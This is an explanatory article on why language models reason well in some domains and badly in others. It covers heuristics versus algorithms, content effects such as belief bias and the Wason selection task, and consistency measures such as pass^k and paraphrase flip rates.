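# Why language models reason well in one domain and badly in the next, and what decides between conflicting heuristics

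## Heuristics, algorithms and what it means to arbitrate between them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. They reason unevenly. On 8 September 2026, the AI company OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI had formulated the whole result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, as 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Yet leading models of the same year sometimes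 fail to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them, one of the elementary questions in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026).

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) gave this unevenness its usual name, the "jagged frontier". AI does some tasks easily but can't do others that seem about as hard. In the paper's experiment, consultants with access to GPT-4 produced work that was more than 40% better in quality than that of colleagues without it on tasks inside the frontier, but they were 19 percentage points less likely to solve a task chosen to lie outside it.

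Calling a model's competence "jagged" describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) points out that in a large system, researchers rarely know which intermediate quantities a task requires, or whether the network computes, uses and keeps them. In one family of explanations, a model applies many partial rules, each good for some inputs, and makes errors when the rules conflict and the wrong one determines the answer. Making this idea precise requires an account of how a model arrives at an answer.

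### From a prompt to an answer

The program cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. A neural network transforms these lists layer by layer, mostly by multiplying the numbers by weights set in training and adding the results. The network then gives every token in its vocabulary a score. To convert the scores into probabilities, a standard formula raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. The program picks a token, usually one of the likelier ones, appends it to the text and runs the network again for the next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

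Log-odds are more convenient than probabilities for comparing two possible answers. They are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so zero means the answers are equally likely and +1 means the first is about 2.7 times as likely as the second. When each answer is a single token, the log-odds are the difference between the two tokens' scores.

Most of what the weights encode comes from pretraining. The developer runs the network over an enormous collection of text, and after each prediction an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. The procedure reinforces any regularity that improves prediction, whether it is a valid pattern of argument or merely a common one.

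A later stage of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, does reward correctness. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. This requires subjects where a program can check the answers, above all mathematics and code. *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, in Quanta Magazine, notes that code either runs or it doesn't. In his *2025 LLM Year in Review*, which Willison (2025) excerpted, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called this the new major stage of training in 2025 and attributed most of that year's progress to much longer runs of it on models of roughly unchanged size.

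Chain of thought is the intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. In 2022 researchers noticed that models did better on simple logic and arithmetic if the prompt contained examples of written-out reasoning or a request to think step by step. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was the first of the "reasoning models", which produce such text without prompting. In both cases, each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so later steps can use earlier results, even if the network could not have computed everything in one pass. Researchers dispute whether the text describes the computation that produced the answer.

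### Heuristics and algorithms

A heuristic is a rule that maps a feature of the input to an answer that is often but not always right. An algorithm is a procedure that gives the right answer for every valid input, whatever the input is about.

One quick rule for adding 38 and 56 is to add the tens (3 + 5 = 8), add the ones (8 + 6 = 14) and keep only the last digit of the ones, which gives 84. The schoolbook procedure carries the 1 and gives the correct answer, 94. The quick rule is a heuristic. It works whenever the two final digits total nine or less, which is true of 55 of the 100 possible pairs. It never fails on prices in whole tens, so a test made up of round prices would not reveal the problem, but it always fails on numbers that all end in 5 or more. Carrying is an algorithm, and it works in all of these cases. In this sense, a heuristic's reliability depends on the domain (the subject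 matter or type of task), while an algorithm's does not.

An algorithm's guarantee holds only if the algorithm is carried out correctly on the right inputs. A language model may make occasional errors while running a correct procedure. It must also first extract the right numbers from the prompt, and that step may itself rely on heuristics. A model can therefore get a word problem about apples wrong even if it answers the same sum correctly when given only the numbers.

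In 2019 McCoy and colleagues showed that the language model BERT relied partly on word overlap when judging whether one sentence follows from another. If every word of the conclusion occurred in the premise, it tended to accept the inference. This heuristic did well on common test sets, but it fails on a pair such as "the judge thanked the witness" and "the witness thanked the judge", which use the same words but do not imply each other. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) discusses this case and argues that a heuristic may be valid across a narrow or a wide range of environments, so how robust it looks depends on where one tests it.

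A correct answer does not reveal the procedure that produced it. Yetman imagines a driver who reaches a school from an unfamiliar starting point. The driver may have a map, have tried every road, or have a habit of turning right that happens to lead to the school in this town. Memorisation alone is the easiest explanation to rule out, since a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 does not include 13 × 12. Yetman cites an experiment by Li and colleagues with Othello-GPT, a network trained only on move sequences from the board game Othello. With a quarter of the game's possible lines missing from its training data, the network produced legal moves 99.98% of the time. It must have used some general rule, but we cannot tell from the score whether that rule is an algorithm.

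*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows that a high test score can be misleading. Bhatia trained a small network of the same type as ChatGPT's on a million solutions that a conventional algorithm had produced for the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The network solved all but two of 3,000 newly scrambled boards, and on 2,996 of them it played exactly the algorithm's moves. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that could not move. It also failed on a board that was already in order.

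The reason lies in the training data. Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million random boards would contain, on average, less than one. The network had learned a heuristic with a very large domain, which matched the algorithm on well-scrambled boards but differed from it elsewhere. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* describes a similar result in networks trained on a different artificial task. Their predictions were almost perfect on natural inputs, but they misplaced up to a quarter of the probability on specially constructed ones. Both experiments show that a network can have near-perfect average accuracy without having learned an algorithm, though they used small networks trained on a single task, and a commercial model has seen far more varied data.

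Researchers disagree about how far this carries over to the strongest models. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models mostly do not learn the algorithm for a task and instead perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects a prominent piece of evidence for this kind of view, a set of failures that Apple researchers published in 2025. He attributes them to a training quirk absent from GPT-5.5 and later models. Test scores may have difficulty settling the disagreement, because a heuristic becomes harder to distinguish from an algorithm as it works on a wider range of problems. Tal Linzen of New York University and Google proposes the more practical standard that a system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning.

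### Four things arbitration could mean

Two rules the model could apply sometimes give different answers, such as 84 and 94 for the sum above, or "walk" and "drive" when someone asks how to get to a car wash just down the road. These conflicts are the informative cases, because when two rules agree, the answer is the same whichever one produced it. Arbitration is whatever determines which answer the model gives, whether or not a separate mechanism does it. The word could refer to at least four different processes.

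The simplest way to arbitrate between heuristics is additive weighting, in which each rule adds to or subtracts from the score for an answer, and the total determines the answer's probability. Suppose a model has two rules for 38 + 56. A rough estimate (38 is nearly 40, so the total should be near 96) favours 94 over 84 by 3 units of log-odds. A rule that adds the digits without carrying favours 84 by 2. The total is 3 − 2 = +1 in favour of 94, so if these are the only two candidates, the probability of 94 is e/(1 + e) = 2.718/3.718, or about 73%. With the estimate alone, it would have been 95%. Another misleading cue that favoured 84 by 2 would reduce the total to −1 and the probability of 94 to 27%.

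Adding the pushes as log-odds is exactly what Bayes' theorem prescribes when each push matches the strength of its cue's evidence and the cues are independent given the right answer. A sum can go wrong when a cue's reliability changes from case to case but its push does not. For example, a rule that adds without carrying is always right when the final digits total nine or less and always wrong when they total more, so no fixed weight suits both cases.

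Gating deals with this directly by letting one condition switch another rule off, however strong that rule's cue is. If the condition is that the final digits total ten or more, it holds for 38 + 56, so the faulty rule contributes nothing and the estimate's +3 gives 94 a probability of 95%. The difference from additive weighting grows as the misleading cue gets stronger. If the cue's push rises from 2 to 6, additive weighting yields −3, or about a 5% chance of the right answer, while the gated model stays at 95%. But a gate can respond to the wrong condition. If it shut off the estimate instead, the remaining −2 would give the right answer a 12% chance.

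A third possibility, choosing by estimated reliability, has already been studied in neuroscience. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* describes two valuation systems in the brain, one that plans ahead with a model of the world and one that repeats what has paid off before. When they conflict, on an early account, the system whose predictions are less uncertain takes control. *Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* formulates such ideas as competing mathematical models of monkeys' choices. The simplest model combines two learning systems with a fixed weight, while in the others the weight shifts on every trial with the reliability of each system. *Heterogeneity in strategy use during arbitration between experiential and observational learning* reports that people relied on their own experience or on watching others depending on which was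 more reliable, though participants differed in how strongly they did so.

These studies are not evidence about language models, but they show that the claim would require a signal, separate from a rule's push, that tracks how reliable the rule is in the present case. If such a signal halved the faulty rule's push, the total for 38 + 56 would be +2 and the right answer would get a probability of 88%. A model's output probability does not necessarily provide this signal. For example, Bhatia's network gave its first wrong moves on the easy boards a probability of more than 97%.

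Deliberate override is more demanding still. A person who has blurted out 84 may notice that it conflicts with the estimate, stop, and work through the columns on paper. Both answers must be available, something must detect the mismatch, and a further procedure must settle it, however tempting the first answer was. Unlike a gate, an override can handle a conflict that training has built no switch for. Yetman's distinction between conforming to a rule and acting in virtue of it applies here, since an answer that looks like the result of an override may have been produced without one. Chain of thought gives a model room for a real override, because the model can write down the carry and continue from there. But every token of that text also comes from a set of scores, including the token that begins a correction, so what looks like an override may just be more weighing at each token.

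The boundaries between these processes are not sharp. Reliability weighting becomes gating when the weight falls to zero. A push of +20 would also look like a gate against any cue of ordinary strength, so an experiment can establish gating only over the range of strengths it tests. The last step of a language model's network adds up contributions from earlier layers whichever process is at work, so the distinction depends on whether something before that step changes the contributions according to the case.

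When heuristics conflict, a language model may work out which rule is valid for the input, or it may only add up the influence of each heuristic using weights fixed in training. In a fixed sum, the outcome depends on how strong each rule's cue is and how often the rule worked in training. Changing the input can help distinguish the two. If the misleading cue gets stronger while the right answer stays the same, a model that decides by validity should not move, but a fixed sum should. If a single decisive fact changes while the cue stays the same, the first model should switch its answer, but the sum will shift only by the weight that fact got in training.

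## The same inference on different subject matter

An algorithm gives the right answer whatever its input is about, so researchers can look for heuristics by keeping a problem's form and changing its subject matter. Psychologists did this with people long before language models existed, and they call the resulting change in accuracy a content effect.

### Believable conclusions

A syllogism draws a conclusion from two premises, and it is valid if the conclusion must be true whenever the premises are. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) give the example of an argument about students. All students read, and some people who read also write essays, so some students write essays. People often accept this argument, but they are much less likely to accept it when "are professors" replaces "write essays". Both versions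 are invalid because the readers in the second premise might not include any students. Psychologists use the term belief bias for judging an argument by how believable its conclusion is. In a 1983 experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants accepted invalid syllogisms about 90% of the time if the conclusion was believable. They also rejected some valid syllogisms with unbelievable conclusions, though this effect was weaker.

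Lampinen and colleagues gave newly written problems to people and to language models. The models in the paper's 2024 version were Chinchilla, three variants of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, all now long out of date. On syllogisms, people and every model were more accurate when logic and belief agreed. Both erred mainly by accepting believable conclusions whether or not they followed.

On an easier task, by contrast, any effect of content on accuracy was too small to detect, though content still affected the models' confidence. When asked what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, both people and models usually gave the logical answer, that seas are smaller than puddles.

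Additive weighting would produce this combination. Suppose belief raises or lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 1.5. On an easy problem, where the logic contributes 4, the right answer has a probability of 99.6% when belief helps and 92% when it hurts. On a harder problem, where the logic contributes only 1, the probabilities are 92% and 38%. Near-perfect accuracy on an easy test is therefore weak evidence that content has no influence.

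Newer models differ widely in how much accuracy they lose when logic conflicts with intuition. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on syllogisms where the two agreed and on syllogisms where they conflicted. Twelve of the models did worse on the conflicting ones. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B fell from 82% to 35%, and the much larger Llama 3.3 70B from 85% to 54%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 100% to 98.6%, and GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, from 99.2% to 98.4%. Size doesn't explain the difference, and neither does training to reason step by step, since Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking had that training and still lost 28 points.

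SemEval-2026 Task 11 is a contest on belief bias. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) gives the scoring rule, which divides a system's accuracy by 1 + ln(1 + CE), where CE is its content effect. If both are in percentage points, a system with 95% accuracy scores 95 when its content effect is zero but only 56 when it is one point. This stops a system from winning through accuracy that depends on believable conclusions. However, a one-point content effect on a few hundred problems could easily be due to chance.

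Content effects also occur in kinds of inference other than syllogisms. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites a study that found them across various rules of propositional logic. In *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ando and colleagues (2026) found them in abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to a hypothesis that would explain it. In their tests, GPT-4, a 2023 model, answered correctly 47% of the time when the rule it had to use agreed with common sense and 35% when the rule contradicted it.

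### Four cards and a rule

The Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, tests reasoning about "if … then" rules. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. People must choose the cards they need to turn over to test the rule. The right choice is D and 7, because only those cards could pair a D with a number other than 3. Most people choose the D, but they are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7. Turning over the 3 doesn't help, because the rule allows any letter on its back. Even mathematics undergraduates and academic mathematicians were right less than half the time in a study that Lampinen and colleagues cite.

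The task is much easier when the rule is a familiar social one. If people drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16, many more people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old. Lampinen and colleagues found that their models also did better on realistic rules, though the advantage was statistically clear in only three of the five. Their human participants, who had to choose exactly two cards, did not do significantly better than chance overall. Those who took longer did better, mainly on the realistic rules.

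In *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) tested nine newer open-weight models on 160 versions of the task. Half used rules that express an obligation or a prohibition, such as that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled, and half used arbitrary rules, like the one about D and 3. Every model did better on the obligation and prohibition problems with every prompt, by 5 to 45 percentage points. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B solved 97.5% of them but only 52.5% of the arbitrary ones. GPT-OSS-20B, which had shown almost no belief bias on syllogisms, solved 67.5% and 40%. Evidently a model can show almost no content effect on one logical task and a large one on another.

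However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of obligation. The link between blood and gloves is familiar, while the arbitrary rules link things that have no common-sense connection, so familiarity could explain some or all of the advantage.

Abe and colleagues also examined which heuristic causes the errors. Wason blamed confirmation bias, a tendency to look for cases that fit the rule. Later researchers proposed matching bias, a tendency to pick the cards that the rule mentions. For "if D, then 3", both predict the usual mistake of choosing D and 3. Their predictions differ when the rule contains a negation. For "if D, then not 3", confirmation bias predicts D and 7, while matching bias still predicts D and 3, which is now the right answer because a 3 with a D on its back would break the rule.

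On obligations and prohibitions, the models' choices fit matching bias better. The card that corresponds to the 7 in Wason's original version is essential, but the rule does not mention it, and GPT-OSS-20B chose it only 47.5% of the time. When a negation meant that the rule did mention the essential card, the model chose it 92.5% of the time. For OLMo 2 32B, an open model from 2025, the figures were 25% and 100%. The other three reasoning models made so few mistakes on these rules that they showed little bias to classify. On the arbitrary rules, all four reasoning models departed from matching bias. When they picked a card that could not break the rule, it was more often one that the rule did not mention.

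Matching is always right on rules of the form "if p, then not q" and always wrong on rules of the form "if p, then q", just as adding without carrying is always right on some sums and always wrong on others.

### Familiar procedures under unfamiliar rules

Experiments on older models suggest that familiarity matters even where common sense has no bearing on the answer. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) changed a background assumption in each of 11 tasks but kept the general procedure the same. One task was to add two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9 and carries at nine instead of ten. For example, 38 + 56 is 94 in base 10 but 105 in base 9. The ones column, 8 + 6, makes one nine with 5 left over, so you write 5 and carry 1. The next column, 3 + 5 + 1, makes exactly nine, which is written 10.

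GPT-4 got every ordinary base-10 sum right but only 23% of those in base 9, or 39% when the prompt told it to think step by step. It could name the next number in base 9 in 90% of cases, so it had not simply missed the instruction. It did much better in base 8 (82%) and base 16 (63%), which are common in computing, than in base 9 or in base 11 (38%), even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Its accuracy at working out what a program does also fell, from 74% to 25%, when list positions were numbered from 1 instead of Python's usual 0.

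Wu and colleagues conclude that the models both reason and recite what they have memorised. Sixteen worked examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 to 88%, and models that did better on the ordinary version of a task usually did better on the altered one as well. Wu and colleagues concede that the altered tasks may be slightly harder in themselves, since sums in base 9 have more digits on average. People might do worse in base 9 too. Wu and colleagues expect that people would manage with enough time, but did not test this.

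In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues offer a general reason for such failures. A network trained to predict text should do better when the task is common in that text and when the right answer is itself a likely piece of text. McCoy and colleagues had reported both effects in several models in 2023. For example, the models were better at reversing a list of words when the reversed list was a likely sequence, although the procedure is the same for any list.

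The 2024 paper repeated some of these tests on o1-preview, an early version of o1. One test was decoding shift ciphers, in which every letter is moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding requires moving each letter back, whatever the message says. o1-preview correctly decoded 92% of the most probable messages and 47% of the least probable. This gap would be expected if the model's answer depends on both the decoded letters and what people usually write, which would correct slips in ordinary messages but introduce errors into unusual ones.

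Earlier models did much better on common versions of tasks than on rare ones. With o1-preview, this gap nearly disappeared on easier problems but remained on harder ones. The model formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9%, but when every word in a list began with *i*, it was substantially better at sorting the list into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order. It also used far more intermediate text on second-letter acronyms than on first-letter ones, despite nearly equal accuracy. Reasoning training may therefore have reduced the penalty for unfamiliar tasks without removing it. McCoy and colleagues did not test arithmetic in other bases, and o1-preview is now two years old.

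### Counting cities and counting chemicals

Counting a list is a much more ordinary procedure than working in base 9, and nothing about it conflicts with common sense. In *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026) tested whether models' counting accuracy depends on what the items are. In their benchmark, WhatCounts, a model has to count the items in a list. The items are separated by vertical bars, with no duplicates or irrelevant entries, and the lists range from about 7 to about 650 items. The items come from six classes: addresses, chemical names, cities, people's full names, phone numbers, and emojis and similar symbols.

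The semantic gap is the difference between a model's accuracy on its best class and on its worst:

Δ(m) = max Acc(m, e) − min Acc(m, e)

Here Acc(m, e) is the share of lists of class *e* that model *m* counts exactly, and the maximum and minimum are taken over the six classes. The gap was 0.41 for OpenAI's o3, 0.24 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, 0.14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.06 for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. All four are from the 2025 generation, and models from late 2026 may behave differently.

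The models that counted better on average had larger gaps. This surprised Ríos-García and colleagues, but a model that miscounts most lists of every class has little room for a gap. The smaller gaps may also be due to chance. With 80 lists per class, a model with an even chance of getting each list right would show an average gap of about 0.14, because random variation alone would separate its best and worst scores across the six classes. The gap for o3 is far too large to be due to chance.

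One of several controls tested whether the gap arises because chemical names are longer, at about 41 tokens each compared with about 3 for cities. The lists in this test had equal numbers of tokens instead of equal numbers of items. The gap hardly changed for o3, grew for the other three models, and was above 0.25 for all four. This rules out the total number of tokens as the cause, but it is a poor test of whether meaning matters. A list of 10,000 tokens holds roughly 240 chemical names or more than 2,000 cities, and the list with more items would be harder to count whatever the items were.

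The tests of list structure are more informative. The gap was still 0.40 for o3 and 0.24 for Claude when the prompt named the separator, and 0.41 and 0.25 when each item had a tag around it, so the tags did not help these two models. They may have helped DeepSeek-V3, whose gap fell to 0.025. In another test, the models had to copy the list and add the tags themselves. All except o3 were more accurate at this than at counting, though their accuracy still varied by class.

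The last control shuffled the tokens within each item, which destroys most of the meaning but leaves the count unchanged. Accuracy changed substantially, especially for the stronger models, and Ríos-García and colleagues take this as evidence that meaning matters. But when the prompt also named the separator, shuffling made little difference. They suggest in an appendix that the models may be responding to the tokens typical of a class rather than to their meaning. If so, the gap is not semantic, but accuracy still depends on something irrelevant to the count.

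In preliminary tests, more than half of each model's wrong answers were multiples of ten. Slips in a real count would produce a multiple of ten only about a tenth of the time, so the models were probably often estimating rather than counting. More reasoning effort did not close the gap for o3. With a tool for running Python code, which makes the task trivial, the models were more accurate, but their gaps were wider.

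Further training on unrelated material can change which classes a model fails on. Ríos-García and colleagues compared versions of Tulu 2 13B, an older open model, that other researchers had each trained on 60,000 examples from one of three datasets unrelated to counting. Average accuracy barely moved, from 22% to 20% or 21%. But after training on one of the datasets, accuracy on phone numbers rose from 20% to 30%, making them the easiest class, while accuracy on cities fell from 24% to 19% and on addresses from 16% to 9%. Scores on GSM8K, a standard set of school math problems, changed by at most 2.4 points, so they would have been little help in detecting these shifts. Some of the changes may be noise, since a different training method on the same data raised accuracy on phone numbers only to 23%.

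### People and models compared

People also show content effects, which makes those of models harder to judge. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models, 42 of them open-weight, short everyday scenarios with two possible completions each. People chose the right completion 71% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%. Google's Gemma 4 12B, whose answers best matched the human pattern, scored 61%.

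Small changes in wording affected both people and models. If the soup is on the stove and Ali turns on the stove, the soup gets warmer, and both usually get this right. If the soup is on the table instead, it gets colder, but both often choose "warmer". In further questions that changed only the object, 79% of people correctly answered that coffee on the table would get colder, but fewer than 1% did so for stew. Another question was whether knocking over an empty vessel makes the table wet. Switching between "jar" and "teapot" changed the answers of both people and models, although the paper is inconsistent about which word led to more errors.

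Inattention does not explain all of this. In a second group, people who got a question wrong tended to get it wrong again later, and they wrote justifications for their answers. But some of the questions may be flawed. Guessing between two options would give 50%, so a score below 1% means almost everyone understood the stew question the same way. When a story mentions someone turning on a stove, readers may assume the stove matters to the stew, as they reasonably would in ordinary conversation. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their problems are somewhat ambiguous.

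They conclude that people and models both predict everyday events largely by matching patterns. Part of their evidence comes from the models' attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Some heads' effect on the answer depended mainly on the objects in the story, and others' depended mainly on the relation between those objects, such as "north of". Switching off the object-sensitive heads made Gemma's answers much less like people's, while switching off the relation-sensitive heads had a smaller effect. This is good evidence about why Gemma resembles people, but it cannot establish that human brains work the same way. It also has little bearing on GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-R1, which resembled people less because they avoided many of the mistakes people make.

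If getting coffee right and stew wrong proves that a model does not reason, it proves the same about people, and few would accept that. The errors still matter, because someone who relies on an answer needs it to be correct, even if a person would have made the same mistake. Studdiford and Lupyan also note that people can step back and recognise such an error, or use a diagram or pen and paper for formal problems. Errors that people share with models may be more dangerous than others, because a human reviewer is less likely to notice them.

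The comparison with people explains some results better than others. Models learn from text that people wrote, so it is not surprising if they acquire people's belief bias or their expectations about stoves. It is harder to explain o3's counting this way, because a person can tick off chemical names one at a time just as easily as cities. WhatCounts did not test whether people's accuracy depends on the class.

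## Measuring inconsistency and separating it from noise

When a model does well on one subject and badly on another, the subject may be the cause, but so may luck or a flaw in the test. The simplest measure is the accuracy gap between two domains, A and B:

gap = Acc(A) − Acc(B)

Here Acc is the share of a domain's questions that the model answers correctly. The semantic gap in the counting experiments was also a difference in Acc, between the best and worst of six classes. If a model gets 85 of 100 medical questions right and 75 of 100 legal ones, the gap is 10 percentage points. With only 100 questions per domain, that gap has a standard error of about 5.6 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −1 to 21 points.

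Average accuracy also doesn't show how a model's errors are distributed. Suppose two models both score 90%. The first has a 90% chance of getting any question right, while the second always gets the same 90% of questions right and the rest wrong. Asking again will usually correct the first model's errors, but never the second's.

### One success or every success

Two further measures tell these models apart. If a model has a chance pᵢ of answering question i correctly and makes k separate attempts at it, then:

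pass@k = average over all questions of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

pass^k = average over all questions of pᵢ^k

Pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. The first model has a pass@4 of 99.99% and a pass^4 of 66%, while the second scores 90% on both.

Pass@k is the right measure when something can pick out the correct attempt, such as a program that checks proofs. It is misleading when answers are easy to guess, since guessing at random on yes-or-no questions gives a pass@4 of 94%. Pass^k is more relevant when nobody will check the answers.

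Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, cites a result from τ-bench, an earlier test of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools). GPT-4o succeeded 60% of the time on a single attempt, but it succeeded on all eight attempts at the same task only 25% of the time. A model with a 60% chance on every task would succeed on all eight only 1.7% of the time, so GPT-4o must have been very reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

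*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) used similar measures on root cause analysis, the task of finding out why a system failed. It ran a weaker model, Luna, and a stronger one, Sol, three times each. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol. But the share solved in some runs and not in others fell from 32–36% with Luna to 7–8% with Sol, so most of the improvement was in reliability.

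### Humanity's First Exam

Kelly and colleagues measured this kind of reliability with Humanity's First Exam, a benchmark of elementary questions that Google DeepMind released in November 2026. Its 544 prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the logic. One of the public prompts shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

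The main measure is family pass^4. As Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, a model gets credit for a family only if it succeeds on four attempts at each of the four prompts, which makes 16 correct answers. If its chances on the four prompts are p₁ to p₄, then:

family pass^4 = average over all families of (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^4

DeepMind sampled each prompt six times, with no web search or code. The usual estimate of pass^4 from six attempts is the fraction of the 15 possible groups of four that contain no error. A single wrong answer leaves only 5 error-free groups, which lowers the prompt's estimated pass^4 from 1 to 1/3.

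The top five of the 18 models tested got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on family pass^4. On the latter measure, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

Independent errors would have caused a much larger fall than the one from 97% to 86%. A family requires sixteen correct answers, and a model with an independent 97% chance of getting each one right would get all sixteen right 61.4% of the time (0.97^16). The figure for four answers, 88.5% (0.97^4), would apply if the model answered each prompt either always correctly or always incorrectly, and the prompts it failed were scattered at random among the families.

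The top models' errors must therefore cluster. At 97% accuracy, a family of sixteen answers contains 0.48 errors on average. If errors fell at random, about 39% of families would have at least one, and those families would average 1.2 each. But only about 14% of families had any errors, so those families must have averaged about 3.4 each. Heuristics that work only on certain inputs would produce this clustering, but so would anything else that makes some families harder than others.

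Clustering also affects what the scores imply for longer tasks. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks because its errors compound. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would fail most tasks of 23 or more steps. If errors cluster, the model will do better than this on long tasks made up of steps it handles well, and worse on those that repeatedly require one of its weak skills.

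Kelly and colleagues used a seed question only if at least one of five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. The scores therefore don't estimate how often models fail on everyday questions. The questions are also not trivial for people. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, but that the raters' average accuracy was 90.8%, below that of the top models.

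Much of the exam also tests vision. According to Rojas, 79 of the 136 families include images. Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to errors in visual perception and found that extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. A model that misreads an image may still reason correctly from that misreading, so the exam is only partly evidence about reasoning.

### The same question in other words

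Rewording can change many individual answers without changing a model's score. Two rates capture this:

change rate = questions whose result changes ÷ all questions

flip rate = questions that go from right to wrong ÷ questions that were right as first worded

Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. When the questions are reworded, it gets 8 of those 80 wrong and 8 of the other 20 right. Accuracy is still 80%, but the change rate is 16% (16 of 100 questions) and the flip rate is 10% (8 of the 80 it first got right).

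In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) measured such changes in 13 models, the newest from 2025. They took questions from two factual and two mathematics datasets and had GPT-4.1-mini reword each question several times. They discarded rewordings that were nearly identical to the original or failed either of two automatic checks on meaning. To exclude random variation, they had each model always choose its highest-scoring token.

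Rewording the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than 5 points. But Faghih and colleagues found that for up to 23% of questions, the result on the original wording differed from the most common result across all wordings. Models answered up to 47% of questions correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. The highest figures came from very small models, but larger ones were also inconsistent. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems as originally worded, yet got mixed results on 15% of them.

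On factual questions, however, Faghih and colleagues counted declining to answer as a separate result, so not every change is between right and wrong. Qwen3 1.7B got mixed results on 47% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, but answered only about 1% of them correctly. Most of those changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

Some rewordings may also have changed the question. On GSM8K, GPT-4.1 averaged 4.3 points lower across all wordings than on the original, and the tiny Qwen3 0.6B averaged 4.4 points lower, although it started from only 63%. If fragile reasoning were the only cause, the weaker model should probably have lost more. The similar losses could mean that a few percent of the rewordings were faulty, or that both models had seen the original wording in training. Human annotators agreed with 92% to 98% of the paraphrases. If 4% were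 faulty and each question had five paraphrases, about 18% of questions would have at least one faulty version. But when Faghih and colleagues ran a stricter check with several judges, their conclusions did not change.

Faghih and colleagues also compared the share of questions that a model got right on at least one wording with the share it got right on all of them. These measures correspond to pass@k and pass^k, but use different wordings instead of repeated attempts. In some cases, a model got 30% of questions right on at least one wording but not on all of them. They conclude that models often have knowledge they cannot reliably retrieve. This is plausible, but each extra wording also gives the model another chance to guess correctly.

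### Checking consistency without the right answer

Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, can find errors even when nobody knows the right answer. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, or none, and compares the two outputs. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, give the example of replacing "All birds can fly" with the logically equivalent "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird". If a model answers that Tweety the bird can fly under one premise and that Tweety can't under the other, at least one answer is wrong.

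If f(x) is the model's answer to the original and f(x′) its answer to the transformed version, then:

violation rate = pairs where f(x) ≠ f(x′) ÷ all pairs

For example, a model that gives different answers on 12 of 50 pairs has a violation rate of 24%.

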